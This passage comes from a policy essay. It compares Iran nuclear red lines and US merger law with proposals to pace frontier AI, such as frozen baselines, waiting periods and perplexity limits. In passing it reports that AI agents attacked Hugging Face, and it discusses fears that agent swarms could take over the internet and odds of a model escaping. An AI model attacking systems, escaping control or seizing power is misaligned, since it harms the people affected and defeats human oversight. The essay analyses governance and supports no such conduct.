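In March 2023 an Israeli official said that Iran enriching uranium above 60 per cent could trigger an attack. According to Axios' *Iran enriching uranium above 60% could trigger strike, Israeli official says* (2023), Israel refused to name 90 per cent as the threshold because Iran would then feel free to accumulate uranium enriched to just below it. Less than three months later a senior official told the Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom (2023) that the threshold was 90 per cent. The two anonymous officials may have been speaking loosely,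 but Iran had to work out which of them to believe.

American policy moved in the other direction. In April 2025 the envoy Steve Witkoff suggested that talks would focus on verifying limits to enrichment. *U.S. backs away from envoy saying Iran can keep enriching uranium*, by Shala and Tirone for Bloomberg, reported that the administration retreated from this the next day. By May, Witkoff's red line was that Iran could not keep "even 1% of an enrichment capability", according to The Times of Israel. Iran had consistently offered to limit enrichment but not to abandon it.

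A ban on all enrichment leaves no room to advance just short of the line, but a country that has enriched for years cannot safely keep any enrichment program under it. Lebovic warned that a government that draws an explicit line may end up acting mainly to protect its credibility.

Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined by bombing Fordow. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Iran had not enriched uranium to 90 per cent, the last line that an Israeli official had publicly described. In February 2026, Axios' *Trump's Iran options* (2026) reported that Iran was not enriching, and that the United States and Israel were threatening to strike again if it resumed. The two countries attacked on 28 February anyway. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argues that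 Trump had probably chosen war by the end of the third round of talks. It adds that the American threat assessment published in March did not indicate that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

This is the best evidence for the view that moving the lines did more harm than leaving early steps unpunished. After 2018, and even more after 2026, Iran had reason to doubt that stopping would keep it safe. Defenders of the strikes can reply that Iran still held its 60 per cent uranium and was refusing inspections. Trump said in November that he would "do it again", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

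A ceasefire began on 8 April, and a memorandum in June ended the war. The memorandum called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). The two sides then missed a 17 August deadline for a final agreement (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026). The head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council insists that the uranium will not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

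The strikes also left the inspectors without much of the knowledge they'd had. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the 2025 attack. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency had seen regular traffic at the tunnels where it thinks Iran keeps its uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

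### Stopping concentration early

American merger law starts from the opposite worry, that a series of modest deals will leave a few companies in control of a market before any single deal looks alarming. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 restricted companies from buying their competitors' shares. Companies got round it by buying factories and other assets until Congress closed the gap in 1950. The amended law forbids a merger whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The word "may" lets the government act against probable harm, and courts say the aim is to stop a trend in its "incipiency".

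In *Brown Shoe* (1962), the Supreme Court blocked a merger partly because of a trend towards concentration in the shoe industry. Brown made about 4 per cent of American shoes, and in 1956 it had bought Kinney, a chain with about 1.2 per cent of national retail shoe sales by value. Their combined share of men's, women's or children's shoe sales exceeded 5 per cent in 118 cities. Chief Justice Earl Warren reasoned that if the Court approved a merger achieving 5 per cent control, it might have to approve similar ones by Brown's competitors. The result would be the oligopoly that Congress wanted to avoid, and it would be hard to undo.

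The Court's reasoning is an answer to a company that asks why it should be singled out. The Court counted the later mergers that other companies would demand once they had the precedent, and did not claim that Brown and Kinney would do much damage by themselves. A deterrer facing ten AI developers would likewise have to count the other nine.

*Von's Grocery* (1966) went further. Von's and Shopping Bag were the third and sixth largest grocery chains in Los Angeles, with 7.5 per cent of sales between them. The majority stressed that the number of single-store owners had fallen from 5,365 in 1950 to 3,818 in 1961, while chains kept buying small competitors. The Court ordered the company to break up, six years after the merger. Also in 1966, it ruled against a merger that gave the brewer Pabst 4.49 per cent of national beer sales.

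Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting in *Von's*, pointed out that the leading chain, Safeway, had lost market share, falling from 14 to 8 per cent in ten years, and that new chains kept appearing. He wrote that the only consistency he could find in the merger cases was that "the Government always wins".

A measure that agencies adopted later shows how small the deal was. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds up the squares of every company's market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. A merger of companies with shares a and b raises the index by

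(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

The merging firms in *Von's* had a combined market share of 7.5 per cent, so the merger could have added at most 2 × 3.75 × 3.75, or about 28 points, to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. Under the agencies' current guidelines, a merger is presumed harmful on this measure only if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800.

### The critics and the retreat

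In *The Crisis in Antitrust* (1965), the law professors Robert Bork and Ward Bowman attacked the idea of incipiency itself. They argued that industries usually start to concentrate because larger companies have become more efficient, so a court that blocks mergers because of the trend also blocks the improvement that caused it. Shoppers then pay higher prices, and the loss goes unnoticed because the cheaper shops never open.

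Warren had partly conceded the point for the Court when he wrote that Congress accepted occasional higher prices to keep small, locally owned businesses. So blocking some of the deals that economists later called harmless was not a mistake by the law's standards at the time. Critics wanted the law to pursue a different goal as well as rely on better evidence.

In 1983, Espen Eckbo used share prices to test whether the government had challenged harmless mergers. If a merger were going to raise prices across an industry, competitors would profit too, so their shares should fall when the government challenges it. Eckbo found little sign of this in the mergers he studied, which suggests that many of them were harmless. Share prices are indirect evidence, though, because investors may have expected the challenge or reacted to something else.

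The courts retreated without overruling either case. In 1974 the Supreme Court allowed a coal merger in *General Dynamics* because market shares overstated the acquired company's ability to compete in future. The Justice Department's 1968 guidelines had a rule for markets where the largest firms' combined share had grown by about 7 points within the previous decade. The department would normally challenge any of those firms that tried to buy a competitor with about 2 per cent of the market. New guidelines in 1982 dropped that rule and left mergers in unconcentrated markets largely alone. By 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington was treating market shares as only a starting point.

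The lenient period also had critics. The economist John Kwoka's 2015 review of studies of completed mergers found that most had led to higher prices, though FTC economists Michael Vita and David Osinski disputed his sample and methods. In Los Angeles, Vons bought Safeway's local stores in 1988, Safeway took over Vons in 1997, and Albertsons bought Safeway in 2015. A court blocked Albertsons from merging with Kroger in December 2024. Many of the intervening deals may have been good for shoppers, but the trend that worried the Court in 1966 seems to have been real.

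### The 2023 guidelines

The Justice Department and the FTC revived both concerns in the 2023 Merger Guidelines. Guideline 7 tells officials to consider whether an industry's trend towards consolidation makes a merger riskier. If several different companies merge at about the same time, officials may examine those mergers in light of the combined trend. Guideline 8 lets the agencies examine a company's whole series of acquisitions.

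Suppose a market has 16 companies with equal shares of 6.25 per cent, and they pair off in eight mergers. The index doubles from 625 to 1,250, but each merger adds only 78 points, so none reaches the numerical test's 100-point threshold. Guideline 7 would still let officials consider the eight mergers together. If the remaining companies then began to pair off, the second of those mergers would raise the index to 1,875 and fail the numerical test.

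In September 2023, three months before the guidelines, the FTC brought the first major case against a series of deals. It sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners and the investment firm Welsh Carson over the purchase of more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas, arguing that the purchases had let the anaesthesia company raise prices. A judge dismissed the claims against Welsh Carson in 2024 but allowed the case against the anaesthesia company to go ahead. Proving a plan was easier because one buyer made all the purchases. The agencies have much less experience using trends against companies that acted separately.

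The FTC's chairman under President Trump, Andrew Ferguson, kept the merger guidelines in February 2025. But they do not bind courts, and an administration can keep them while applying them less. In July 2026 lawyers at the firm Paul Weiss described the Justice Department's faster review option as "commercially friendly" and a departure from the previous administration's position (Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*). Federal enforcers settled a number of merger cases in the first half of the year, while state attorneys general took on more merger work themselves, including Paramount's deal for Warner Bros. Discovery (Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026*). Merger policy can thus creep as well, because companies can wait for an administration that enforces it less instead of crossing a line.

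### Comparing the two records

The two deterrers faced very different consequences for acting. *Von's* took the government years of litigation, but nobody was going to retaliate against it for breaking up a grocery chain. After the 2026 attack, Iran shut the Strait of Hormuz, a vital shipping route, and Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for his party's losses in the midterm elections. Given this difference, it is not surprising that governments tolerated a rise in uranium enrichment from 3.67 to 4.5 per cent, while the Supreme Court ruled against a merger that covered only 7.5 per cent of the Los Angeles grocery trade.

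Easy enforcement also led to mistakes, because it let the government challenge mergers on thin evidence. These mistakes could be corrected, though it took about twenty years. Losing companies published their arguments, economists examined the results, and later judges narrowed the rule. Mistakes about Iran are harder to find and to reverse. If the 2026 attack was unnecessary, no court will rule that it was, and the inspectors who might have supplied the evidence are shut out.

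Merger enforcement influenced companies that were never sued. The economist George Stigler concluded in 1966 that the 1950 law had strongly discouraged mergers between competitors. Companies also turned to buying businesses in unrelated industries, and conglomerates boomed in the 1960s. Economists disagree about how much of that boom the law caused.

Nobody knows yet what other governments have learned from Iran. They might conclude that enriching uranium invites attack, or equally that Iran's mistake was to stop enriching at 60 per cent, since North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons and nobody has bombed it. An Iranian official reportedly raised the North Korean example with European diplomats as early as June 2019.

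### What carries over to AI developers

For a regulator facing AI companies in its own country, merger law is a closer model than nuclear control. It shows that a government can lawfully stop a small step because of what many other companies are likely to do next, and that this is practical when officials can act through courts. Since 1976 American companies have had to report large mergers before completing them, which lets the government object while the deal is still easy to stop. An AI developer could likewise report a release before making it.

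Bork and Bowman's objection is stronger for AI, however. Customers pay for better models, so a rising trend in capability is even weaker evidence of harm than a rising trend in shop ownership. If the hospital officials blocked every release because scores were climbing, they would block improvements in programming and medicine along with the intrusion skills. To avoid that, they would need evidence about the dangerous ability itself.

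Merger officials also have advantages that AI officials lack. A merger has a date and a contract, and market shares must add up to 100 percent, so the worst outcome is known. A court can order a merged company to sell some of its shops, even if the separation is messy, but it can't recall a released open-weight model. American courts can reach foreign companies that merge and sell in America, but a developer abroad can publish a model without having any American business to lose.

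Iran's case fits a contest between rival states better, including the sabotage proposals discussed earlier. Iran declared most of its steps and inspectors measured them, yet governments still disagreed for years about which steps deserved a response. AI developers would probably declare fewer of their steps, and those steps would probably be harder to measure. The one line that Iran held to for years was close to a natural break, between 60 and 90 per cent enrichment, and few AI thresholds have such a break. A government whose data centres had been sabotaged could also copy Iran and stop letting outsiders inspect them.

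The most important difference is that a single leadership controlled every Iranian centrifuge, so Iran could slow down in 2023 in exchange for sanctions relief. Nobody can make that bargain for ten AI companies unless their governments impose it.

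## Which rules would catch the total instead of the single step?

A limit on the size of each step does not limit the number of steps. If each of thirty releases raises the risk 5 per cent above that of the one before, the risk ends up 4.3 times as high, as the shared-baseline calculation showed. Governments could use at least five kinds of rule that address the total more directly, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proposed versions of several of them.

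| Rule | What officials measure | Who decides | What it stops | How a developer can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | Each model's risk against a fixed reference | Whoever keeps the reference and runs the tests | One release loosening the limit for the next | Lobbying for a later reference date |
| Trigger on the total | The best result that any developer has reached | The body that collects the results | The excuse that one release added little | Rushing models out early, or keeping strong ones in-house |
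| One duty for all | Whether each developer did the required test | A regulator, if it can refuse permission | Developers breaking the rule because others do | Swamping the testers with releases |
| Speed limit | Time, or progress per year | An agency, or the company itself | Steps that come faster than defences | Dividing a large gain into small ones |
| Denial upstream | Chips, where they are, and how well companies guard model weights | Export officials and chip makers | Reliance on a deterrer's nerve | Smuggling, theft, better algorithms |

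### A frozen baseline

Suppose a regulator assigns a risk of 1 to the riskiest model on sale on a chosen day and forbids anything above 1.05. The first developer may go to 1.05. Under a shared baseline, the second could then go 5% higher, to 1.1025. Under this rule, the second and the thirtieth must also stop at 1.05, so the riskiest permitted model stays at 1.05 however many releases follow.

This works for misuse, since a criminal will pick the most dangerous model available. It works less well for accidents, because their risk adds up across models. If thirty models each independently had the 1 per cent chance of escape used earlier, the chance that at least one escaped would be 26 per cent, even though none was riskier than the first. A government worried about accidents would have to limit the number of models too.

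The rule would also forbid a great deal. In the hospital example the reference score is 20, so a 5 per cent margin puts the limit at 21, and all ten releases break it. That margin is a single task, which is about the size of the noise that remains after 25 test runs. With a more practical limit of twice the reference, the first five releases would pass and the sixth would fail. The ban would cover the whole model, including whatever it had learned about programming or medicine. Moonshot's previous model scored 33 for hacking ability. If officials had frozen the limit 5 per cent above that score, they would have had to ban Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81, despite the filter.

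Sooner or later somebody will ask for a new reference date, perhaps for good reasons such as better hospital defences. If the regulator reset the reference every January to the riskiest lawful model, the limit would rise by 5 per cent a year and reach 4.3 times its original level in thirty years. Scheduled updates would therefore limit how fast risk rises, but not the total increase. Officials should also keep the old model's original score instead of retesting the model, because an old model does better with new software tools, and a retest would raise the limit without anyone amending it.

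### A trigger on the industry's total

A regulator could instead watch the best score any developer has reached. The hospital officials might announce that once any model completes 40 tasks, every developer must prove that its safeguards work. The fifth release would trigger this duty, but the fifth developer would face no penalty, so the officials would not have to explain why they had singled it out. American merger officials similarly consider the trend across an industry when they judge one deal.

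But developers can see the trigger coming. If the duty applies only to later models, each developer has a reason to hurry and release before the trigger. Fishing regulators had the same problem when they set a total catch without giving each boat a share. By the early 1990s, Alaska's halibut boats were racing one another through a season that lasted only a few days a year.

Applying the duty to models already on sale removes most of the advantage of releasing early. But a regulator can't impose new safeguards on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a trigger gives open-weight developers the strongest reason to rush. A trigger that counts only released models would also miss the models companies keep for their own research.

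### One duty for every developer

If developers must submit every new model for testing, officials don't have to choose whom to punish. This rule also helps prevent tipping, because a developer who knows its competitors must obey has less reason to cheat first.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Under the framework it reviewed, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed a deadline.

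Small steps let more models go out untested. Suppose the agency can finish ten evaluations a year on time. If five developers each release three models that year, five models go out untested. If the developers split every release into two smaller ones, twenty go out untested.

A regulator that can refuse permission does not have this problem, although developers may wait longer. The American government has already shown that it can keep models off the market. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), it withdrew Anthropic's best models for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's.

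Testing limits the total only if the regulator also refuses permission above some level. To choose that level, the regulator needs a frozen baseline or something like it.

### A limit on speed

The hospital officials could also let the best score rise by no more than eight tasks a year. The climb from 20 to 60 would then take five years instead of eighteen months, which would give hospitals more time to repair their networks. This is roughly what campaigners and companies now call "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction.

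A speed limit caps the total on any particular date but not in the long run. That is enough if defences improve as fast as the models do. If nobody knows how to defend against the danger, a speed limit only postpones it.

### Denial upstream

Chip controls limit the computing power available for every step, so officials don't have to decide whether any particular release went too far. But as algorithms improve, developers can build more capable systems with the same chips.

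Security for model weights also matters, because a limit on releases does little if a thief can copy a stronger model that the developer has held back. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei supports three bills in Congress that would restrain China's AI development, including one on chip security.

### Amodei's waiting period

In January 2026 Amodei thought that slowing AI down was impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, describes Amodei's 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), as a change of course. Amodei writes that he changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable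 swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

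The essay of 30 November turned this into five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and pacing. Under the speed limit, the most concrete of the five, a company that trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

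Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself, a 14-day commitment that covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). The commitment could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

A required wait after each model limits the rate of progress but not the total, since a company that waits 90 days each time can still build any model it likes. It also slows progress less than it seems to, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by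 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

The group's own estimates come from the same simulation and are similar. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic has postponed its next big training run by six weeks, but because its other research continues, Lifland's simulation shows a delay of only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. He warns that the estimates for the waiting period are highly uncertain.

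Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait produces 2.1 days of delay. At that ratio, a year of delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably need to be longer, because each day of a 14-day wait produced 2.6 days of delay, which suggests that the return falls as the wait grows. Amodei's agency might still be allowed to impose a six-month wait.

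Amodei's wording is vulnerable to salami tactics. The wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could train a series of slightly better models and use each one immediately. Lifland assumed, generously, as he says, that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement. To prevent salami tactics under Amodei's wording, the agency would have to compare each new model with the last one that had completed its waiting period. A company would then have to wait once its small steps added up to a significant one.

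Anthropic's wording also leaves unclear whose frontier a model must advance. If it is the industry's, the wait would not apply to a model that was Anthropic's best yet but slightly behind a competitor's. The rule would then again measure models against a shared baseline. And because the promise binds only Anthropic, a competitor could start using a new Claude model for AI research on the day it went on sale, while Anthropic's own researchers were still waiting.

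Häggström had compared September's proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour near a cliff in thick fog, when the driver ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day waiting period, he changed the 50 to 85. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers a variable speed to a stop, because he thinks halting progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. He also complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. The waiting period is at least a definite answer, and companies would learn from it whether such a rule can work.

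Amodei's last principle comes closer to limiting the total. Lifland describes it as blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block a model, but expects disputes over judgements about risk. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which officials can count.

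### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Its two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in full under the same title, are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of thresholds. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

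He is right about the word "evolving". A limit that evolves can rise whenever companies reach it, and whether safeguards are "sufficient" depends on who judges them. But the phrase "relative to people" is better than it looks, because human ability barely changes from year to year. A limit tied to it would work like a frozen baseline, as long as officials counted only people working without AI. Otherwise every better model would raise the human standard too.

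The proposal that most clearly addresses the total came eight days earlier, from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare models by their pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of a text. If the model gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

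loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options each time. Lower is better.

Pachocki suggests "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. While such a limit stands, it caps the total advance no matter how many developers there are or how small their steps, because nobody may go below the agreed loss. It is also better than a compute threshold, which lets models grow stronger as algorithms improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee making this point.

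Judging by OpenAI's figures, a limit could also come under pressure quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the companies set a limit 0.1 below the loss of today's best model, they would reach it in under eight months at the new rate, compared with four and a half years at the old one. If safety research had not reached its milestone by then, the companies would have to stop or change the limit.

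*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four difficulties that Pachocki named: companies measure loss on different texts, a loss figure doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, nobody knows how low the loss can go, and pretraining loss leaves out progress made after pretraining. Larsen and his colleagues consider the first easy to solve, since a third party could make a shared test set. They take the last more seriously, because they think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

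Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply and makes a similar observation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete regime would need to mitigate. One is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a company at the limit could keep improving its models by putting all its effort into that stage.

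Developers could cheat as well. Larsen and his colleagues imagine a capable model trained never to produce the letter Z. It would give a probability of zero to any text containing one, which makes its loss infinite, so it would comply with any limit on loss. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle with a company that had plausible reasons for using an unusual training method.

A limit on loss also lets companies keep discovering better methods that they aren't yet allowed to use in a frontier model. When somebody raises or breaks the limit, companies could use all these methods at once. This would replace many small steps with one large one, which is easier to punish but gives hospitals much less time to prepare. Larsen and his colleagues would also limit research into pretraining algorithms. They still support Pachocki's proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges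 whether companies comply, a condition he had not specified.

If the milestone concerned safety alone, raising the limit once it was met would not count as erosion under the test used earlier for company frameworks. But Kaplan understands the proposal as one that each company would adopt individually, so each would decide for itself whether it had met the milestone, with a competitor perhaps a few weeks behind.

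### Do the rules favour the companies that wrote them?

Several critics argue that the rules would suit the leading companies. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of holding doomsday fears that "conveniently crush his competition". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. He doubts that the industry should police itself at all. The AI Daily Brief reported similar complaints when more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to pace AI. One was that the industry could, in theory, stop the work itself.

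The strength of the objection depends on the rule. A testing programme that costs every developer $20 million would be a small expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue but would ruin most start-ups. A regulator could avoid this by exempting small models or paying for the tests itself. A waiting period hurts the leader most, because the companies behind it have no frontier model to hold back. A frozen baseline lets followers catch up while the leader stands still, although it also protects the leader from being overtaken.

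Amodei's other positions don't look much like an attempt to escape regulation. Companies that want weak rules usually ask Congress to overrule the states and protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting states to be free to go further than federal law and companies to remain liable even when they comply with it. These positions don't answer Karpf's objection, which is about who should decide, because Anthropic makes the decision in its own 14-day trial.

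### Restraint as a cartel

Competitors usually break antitrust law when they agree to produce less or to delay a better product. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. By the evening of the same day, according to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly backed his call to slow down. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier.

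On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that these public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). This may be hard to prove, because American courts generally want evidence of an actual agreement, not just competitors saying the same thing. Courts also give companies wide freedom to ask the government for a law, even jointly.

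Antitrust law therefore poses no risk to companies that follow a limit Congress imposes, and little risk to a company that adopts a limit alone, but a joint promise not to cross a common limit is risky. Until Congress acts, the law pushes companies towards limits they adopt alone. A company can drop such a limit as soon as a competitor worries it, whereas a joint promise might hold.

Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would cover talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that safety work does not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

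Guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to share test methods or warn one another about incidents. It would do less for a common limit on loss. Regulators can promise not to sue, but they can't stop customers from suing, and customers brought the September case. Only a statute could protect the companies from customers' suits. But a broad one would let a few very large companies agree on how quickly to improve their products, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Congress could reduce the danger by having an agency set the limit, so the companies had nothing to agree on among themselves.

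### Developers who are not bound

These rules don't bind developers in other countries. Suppose foreign developers are nine months behind the American leaders, and the United States freezes its own models at today's level. If the foreign developers keep their current pace, they reach the American limit in nine months. If the United States instead halves its pace, they catch up in eighteen months. In either case, they then move ahead while the American rule still restrains the companies that obey it.

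Foreign developers might also slow down, since they learn partly from the leaders' published research and from their models' answers, but nobody knows by how much. A government can also forbid domestic companies to host or sell a foreign model above the limit. That would keep the model out of ordinary products, but it would not stop a criminal who had downloaded an open-weight copy from using it.

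Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can restrain China in other ways, such as export controls. He also welcomed a hotline that the American and Chinese governments have set up for reporting AI incidents. Lifland thinks this isn't nearly enough. He believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the risk can't become very small without an international agreement. He would pause AI research at once to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

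Their disagreement is mostly about how much time safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, a lead of several months plus tighter chip controls might provide nearly enough time. If it takes ten years, no domestic rule will hold the total down for long enough, and the limit has to apply to Moonshot as well as OpenAI. Chip controls are the only one of the five rules that can constrain Moonshot without Beijing's consent, but Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro while such controls were in force.
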